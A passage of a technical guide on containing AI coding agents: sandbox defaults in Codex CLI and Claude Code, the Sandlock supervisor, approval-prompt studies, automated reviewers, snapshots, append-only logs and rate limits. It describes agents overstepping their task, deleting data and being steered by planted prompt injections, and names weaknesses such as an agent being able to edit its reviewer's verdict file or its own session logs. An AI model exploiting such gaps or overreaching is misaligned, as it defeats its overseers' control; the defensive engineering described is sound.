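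Sandboxes of every kind have had security flaws, so they need prompt updates and are safer when layered. Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, recommends running a coding agent in a fine-grained sandbox inside a disposable container. The sandbox mainly protects files in the home folder, and the container protects the rest of the system from the damage Sakkinen expects an agent to cause sooner or later. Sakkinen suggests gVisor for the container.

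### The defaults in Codex CLI and Claude Code

Most users of coding agents never write a Landlock rule or a Seatbelt profile. What protects them is whatever the product does by default. This table follows OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 and Anthropic's from October 2026:

| | Codex CLI | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No, the user turns it on with `/sandbox` |
| Writable folders | The workspace and temporary folders such as `/tmp` | The working folder, a personal temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
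| Protected files in those folders | Everything in `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Claude Code's settings and extensions, shell start-up files, editor settings, and Git's hooks and configuration |
| Readable files | Almost all the user's files | All the user's files, except in folders that the settings block |
| Network | Off | Only approved hosts, from a list that starts empty |
| Mechanism on macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
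| Mechanism on Linux | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter |
| Mechanism on Windows itself | Codex's own sandbox | None |

Codex recommends these settings when the folder is under version control, and a read-only mode otherwise. OpenAI also offers a mode with no sandbox, `danger-full-access`, but the configuration it has published for its own staff does not allow that mode.

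Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so a sandboxed command cannot commit a change. Claude Code protects only the parts of `.git` that can cause other programs to run, so an agent can commit but can also damage the project's history.

Both products leave most of the user's files readable, including saved login keys. Limiting network access reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a command's output goes back to the model and may end up in a later tool call. Claude Code lets users block particular credential files. It can also give commands a placeholder while its proxy inserts the real password or key into requests to approved hosts. No credentials are blocked by default, so users have to list them.

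Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the host a program requests, but does not normally inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise its real destination, and that approving a broad site such as github.com could give it somewhere to send stolen data. The proxy also does not work with most database software, which makes its own connections, so a report agent built on Claude Code would need to query its database outside the sandbox.

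Some commands can run outside Claude Code's sandbox even when it is turned on. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request to run it again outside. The permission mode determines who approves the request, and in bypass mode nobody does. Each of these exceptions has a setting that turns it off. Even then, the built-in file tools, extensions and hooks run outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises users who want everything inside one boundary to run all of Claude Code in a container or in Anthropic's separate sandbox tool.

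### Sandlock: combining the mechanisms

Landlock and seccomp cannot by themselves limit a process to particular hosts, because Landlock's rules cannot specify a host and seccomp's filters cannot read the address in a connection request. Sandlock, an open-source sandbox that Wang and Zheng published in May 2026, combines the two with a supervisor, a separate program that makes the decisions they cannot. It needs no administrator rights, container image or namespaces.

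Rules that never change, such as which folders a command may read, go directly into Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel applies them at full speed. For a decision that depends on details of the request, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor. If a command tries to connect to a host, for example:

1. The supervisor copies the address from the command's memory.
2. It compares the copy with the list of allowed hosts, whose addresses it looked up when the sandbox started.
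3. If the host is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using the copied address and the command's own socket.

The command cannot swap in another address after the check because the kernel never rereads the original. If Sandlock cannot decide safely, it refuses the request.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a task. An agent may need the internet to install packages but not to run the tests that follow. The developer can write a function that detects the start of the test program and cuts off the network for the rest of the run. This function should not be the only barrier, because an attacker can rename a program to avoid detection.

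Different steps of a task can have different limits. In one example, a command that is allowed to read a private file passes the file's contents through a pipe to a second command that cannot open the file. The report agent could use this arrangement to keep customers' comments away from any program with network access. Sandlock controls what each program can reach but not what passes through the pipe, so a hostile comment could still influence the next step.

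Wang and Zheng measured startup time on a laptop with a six-core processor. Sandlock added about 5 ms to the start of a simple command, for a total of about 6 ms, while Docker took 44 times as long. An agent that runs 100 short commands would wait about half a second with Sandlock and 26 seconds with Docker.

They also tested Redis, a database that handles many small requests:

| | Without a sandbox | Sandlock |
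|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |

These differences are within the normal variation between runs. Docker ran at about 76% of the speed measured without a sandbox. Sandlock is slower when the supervisor has to handle every network message, which raised the time for a small exchange from 20 to 55 millionths of a second. This delay is negligible for an agent because each call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

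There is less evidence for Sandlock's security. It passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks, which included attempts to read a forbidden file and to connect to a host not on the list. These simple checks tested whether the rules worked, but did not test whether a skilled attacker could break out. Python, Node.js and two common development tools ran without changes, but Wang and Zheng have not yet tested a wide range of software.

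Sandlock is not meant to protect against kernel flaws or deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources, and the Sandlock paper recommends a microVM for hostile programs from many users. Sandlock's memory limit is also weaker than a container's, because the supervisor counts only the memory that a program requests through certain system calls, and memory can grow in other ways. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and will not start on older versions, where some of its Landlock rules would be missing.

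Sandlock can also hold back changes to files. When a command writes to a file, the supervisor redirects the change to a separate folder, and the command sees the changed version as if it had written to the original. After the command exits, the developer can apply the changes, discard them or set them aside to inspect. If the report agent's model wrote a program that emptied every old report, the developer could discard the changes and keep the originals. This works only for files, so the developer can't undo anything the program has sent over the network.

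## Approval before an action and recovery after it

Suppose that on Monday 14 December the report agent opens week 49's report and replaces the correct total, 42,810, with 48,210. The operating system allows this because the agent needs write access to the reports folder and the kernel doesn't check the figures. A hostile comment or a query that counts some sales twice could cause the change.

Agents often cause harm within their permitted scope. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports that described real damage or a working attack, 42% involved files outside the project. The rest involved the project folder, where a coding agent usually needs write access.

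When an agent's permissions allow a harmful action, someone can judge the action before it runs, or the developer can make sure it can be undone.

### What a person must see to judge an action

Many approval prompts show a command but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, an ordinary command that compiles a program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the command can also read the user's login key and change the shell's start-up file.

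An exact description of the action may not be enough either. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks for approval to send that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file several steps earlier.

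The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
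| The arguments, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect in plain words, with links to the recorded events behind it. Software outside the agent supplies these facts, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

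Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, and even the best version let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real reviewers might do worse, because they would rarely see an unsafe request and might stop looking for one.

A good approval prompt for the false report would show the old total, the new total and the figure in the database. A manager could then spot the error in seconds. The command alone would show only the new total.

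### Habitual consent

People approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these figures don't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic's later article describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence. A research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers might be more careful with their own files, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But the low stakes would not explain why refusals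 fell as the prompts accumulated.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in reviews of code written by agents. Over time, reviewers approved more changes and wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that they were checking less, though reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more.

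Users can also avoid prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode.

Asking people to set rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

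These rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but participants who set them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action separately. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when asked.

A sandbox is a safer way to reduce the number of approval prompts, because actions within its limits can run without them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer prompts in internal use. OpenAI describes a similar pattern in its own use of Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 need an approval decision.

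### Which actions merit a prompt

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. The harness first refuses any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person for approval. OWASP also reserves human approval for high-impact actions, and recommends building the approval step into the function that performs the action, such as one that publishes social media posts.

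Suppose the managers want the weekly report by email, so the developer adds a function, `send_report`, that runs outside the sandbox. The rules could be:

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Create a new report | Allow | The developer can delete it |
| Overwrite an old report | Allow, after saving a copy | The developer can restore it |
| Email the report to the managers | Ask a person | Nobody can take it back |
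| Email anyone else | Refuse | The task never requires it |

The person should approve the exact text and recipients, and the harness should ask again if either changes before the email goes out.

It may also help to ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject some plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they have a safety concern, but the rejections still show that people read some requests closely.

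### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a second model that approves or refuses actions in place of a person. In Codex, OpenAI explains, it answers requests to cross the sandbox boundary but does not widen the sandbox itself. Claude Code's reviewer works as follows:

1. The harness allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder without a review.
2. For most other actions, including shell commands, the reviewer makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
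3. If the quick check flags an action, the reviewer reasons about it in more detail and makes the final decision.
4. The harness returns any refusal to the agent with a reason, so the agent can try a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it turns to the user, or stops if no user is present.

This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the reviewer to approve a bad action, and hostile text in a document the agent reads doesn't reach the reviewer directly.

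In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

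Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent was overeager and 99.3% of invented cases involving prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

The evidence on whether automated reviewers are better than people is mixed. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, far more than the testers did. In Yan's study, people who approved each action blocked about six percentage points more overreach than an automated reviewer did, but the difference could be due to chance. Each request came with a description of the action, and people had only 18 requests to review, so they had less time to tire.

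The reviewers in Codex and Claude Code would probably both miss the false report. Codex's reviewer does not examine actions inside the sandbox, and Claude Code's reviewer does not examine edits made with the file tool in the project folder. If the agent used a shell command instead, Claude Code's reviewer would examine the command, but it does not see the query results, so it could not compare the total with the database.

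### What happens when a reviewer fails

An automated reviewer can also fail, for example when its model is unavailable. Li and colleagues simulated five such failures in both Claude Code and Codex CLI: a malformed reply, an empty reply, a server error, a dropped connection and no reply for 100 seconds. Both products blocked the action in every case, after one to three minutes of retries, and so followed the principle of fail-safe defaults.

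The researchers also gave the reviewers harmless actions to judge, with gpt-6.1-sol as the model. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30. Claude Code's reviewer approved 14 of the 15 that reached it and refused one involving a harmless test file as "irreversible local destruction". The refusal message included a note that the agent could try another tool.

Li and colleagues found that actions do not go through unchecked when the reviewer breaks down. They did not try to get a harmful action approved, so their results don't show how often a working reviewer would approve one. They did find possible weaknesses in Codex CLI. Its reviewer receives tool output and the agent's own justification, either of which could contain misleading text, and the agent can write to the file that stores the verdict.

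### An overwritten report and a sent email

Suppose the false total reaches both the report and the email to the managers, and somebody approves the email without checking it. The developer had set up a snapshot, a record of a folder's contents at one moment, for 06:00 every Monday. On a disk that uses the Btrfs file system, an administrator could take the snapshot and later restore the report with these commands:

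```sh
# 06:00, before the agent starts
btrfs subvolume snapshot -r /srv/reports /srv/snapshots/2026-12-14

# later, after somebody notices the false total
cp -p --remove-destination \
   /srv/snapshots/2026-12-14/week-49.txt /srv/reports/week-49.txt
```

The `-r` option makes the snapshot read-only. The `--remove-destination` option deletes the current file before copying, so a symbolic link left by the agent can't redirect the copy to another file.

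The report again gives the total as 42,810, but the email is still in every manager's inbox. The developer can send a correction, though by then a manager may have ordered too much stock. The developer could undo the file change because they controlled the folder and the old contents still existed, but they can't control the managers' inboxes or what the managers do after reading the email.

Restoring a file doesn't undo everything the change caused either. If a manager opened the false report before the developer restored the file, the report could still lead to the same bad order. When an agent reads a password, no file changes, but the effect is still irreversible, so a system has to block that access in advance.

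If the harness holds each email for an hour before sending it, the developer can cancel it during that hour. This helps only if someone checks the email in time.

### Snapshots, staged changes and version control

*Version control* programs such as Git can restore earlier versions of a project. But Git saves only the files that users add to it, and users often leave out passwords and large data files. An agent may also be able to damage the saved versions, so developers should keep another copy of them on a server where the agent cannot change it.

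*Snapshots* can cover every file in a folder. With copy-on-write, they need little extra storage because the snapshot and the live folder share stored data until something changes, and the file system then stores only the new parts. Btrfs and ZFS work this way, but the files have to be on a disk in their format. Rolling back a whole folder also discards any changes that people made after the snapshot.

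*Staged changes* stay separate from the original files until somebody accepts them, as in Sandlock. Linux's OverlayFS provides a similar copy-on-write folder, which keeps the agent's changes in a layer on top of the original files. A single layer combines the effects of every command, which makes it hard to undo a single command.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that combines staging with a snapshot after each command. It shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can reverse an unexpected effect and try again. At the end of the session, only the user can accept or discard the remaining changes. YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files, because discarding changes cannot undo a leak.

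In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the task, but they remained staged, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without it, and needed less input from users.

Recovery still depends on someone noticing the problem while a good copy exists. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports, and in those that showed whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately and 10% noticed later. About 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved some permanent loss. A wrong total can go unnoticed for months, so the report agent's developer should keep some snapshots for at least that long.

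### Logs the agent cannot edit

To know what to restore, the developer needs a reliable record of what the agent did. The session records in Claude Code and Codex CLI are unreliable because the agent can rewrite them in bypass mode. Li and colleagues recommend an append-only log outside the agent, in which old entries cannot be changed. It should record every tool call and identify the document or tool result that led to it.

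The report agent's harness could send its log entries to a service that runs under another account, and it should send one before each action and another after. If the harness crashes while sending the email, the developer can see from the first entry that the message may already have gone out. A developer who didn't know this might restart the task and send the email twice.

### The cost of approval and recovery

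Approval takes up a person's time even when nothing is wrong. If the report agent makes 20 tool calls every Monday and each decision takes 33.2 seconds, as with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, approving every call takes about 9.6 hours a year, while approving only the weekly email takes about 29 minutes. The reviewer also sees far fewer prompts, and so has fewer chances to approve one out of habit.

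Recovery mostly uses storage and computing time while the agent runs, though somebody has to review the changes and repair any damage. It therefore suits frequent file changes better than approval does. Emails and payments need approval because no snapshot can reverse them. Users may still approve staged changes out of habit, accepting a long list without reading it.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can take in a given time. According to OWASP, rate limits and monitoring do not prevent excessive agency, but they can reduce the damage. If an agent may take at most *r* harmful actions an hour and somebody stops it after *t* hours, then:

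```
number of harmful actions ≤ r × t
```

An email assistant limited to ten messages an hour could send at most 30 bad ones in three hours, instead of thousands. The limit has to be in the mail server or another place that the agent cannot change.

Rate limits do little when one action can cause all the damage. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database did it in nine seconds. Even a limit of one command an hour would let the report agent send the managers a false total.
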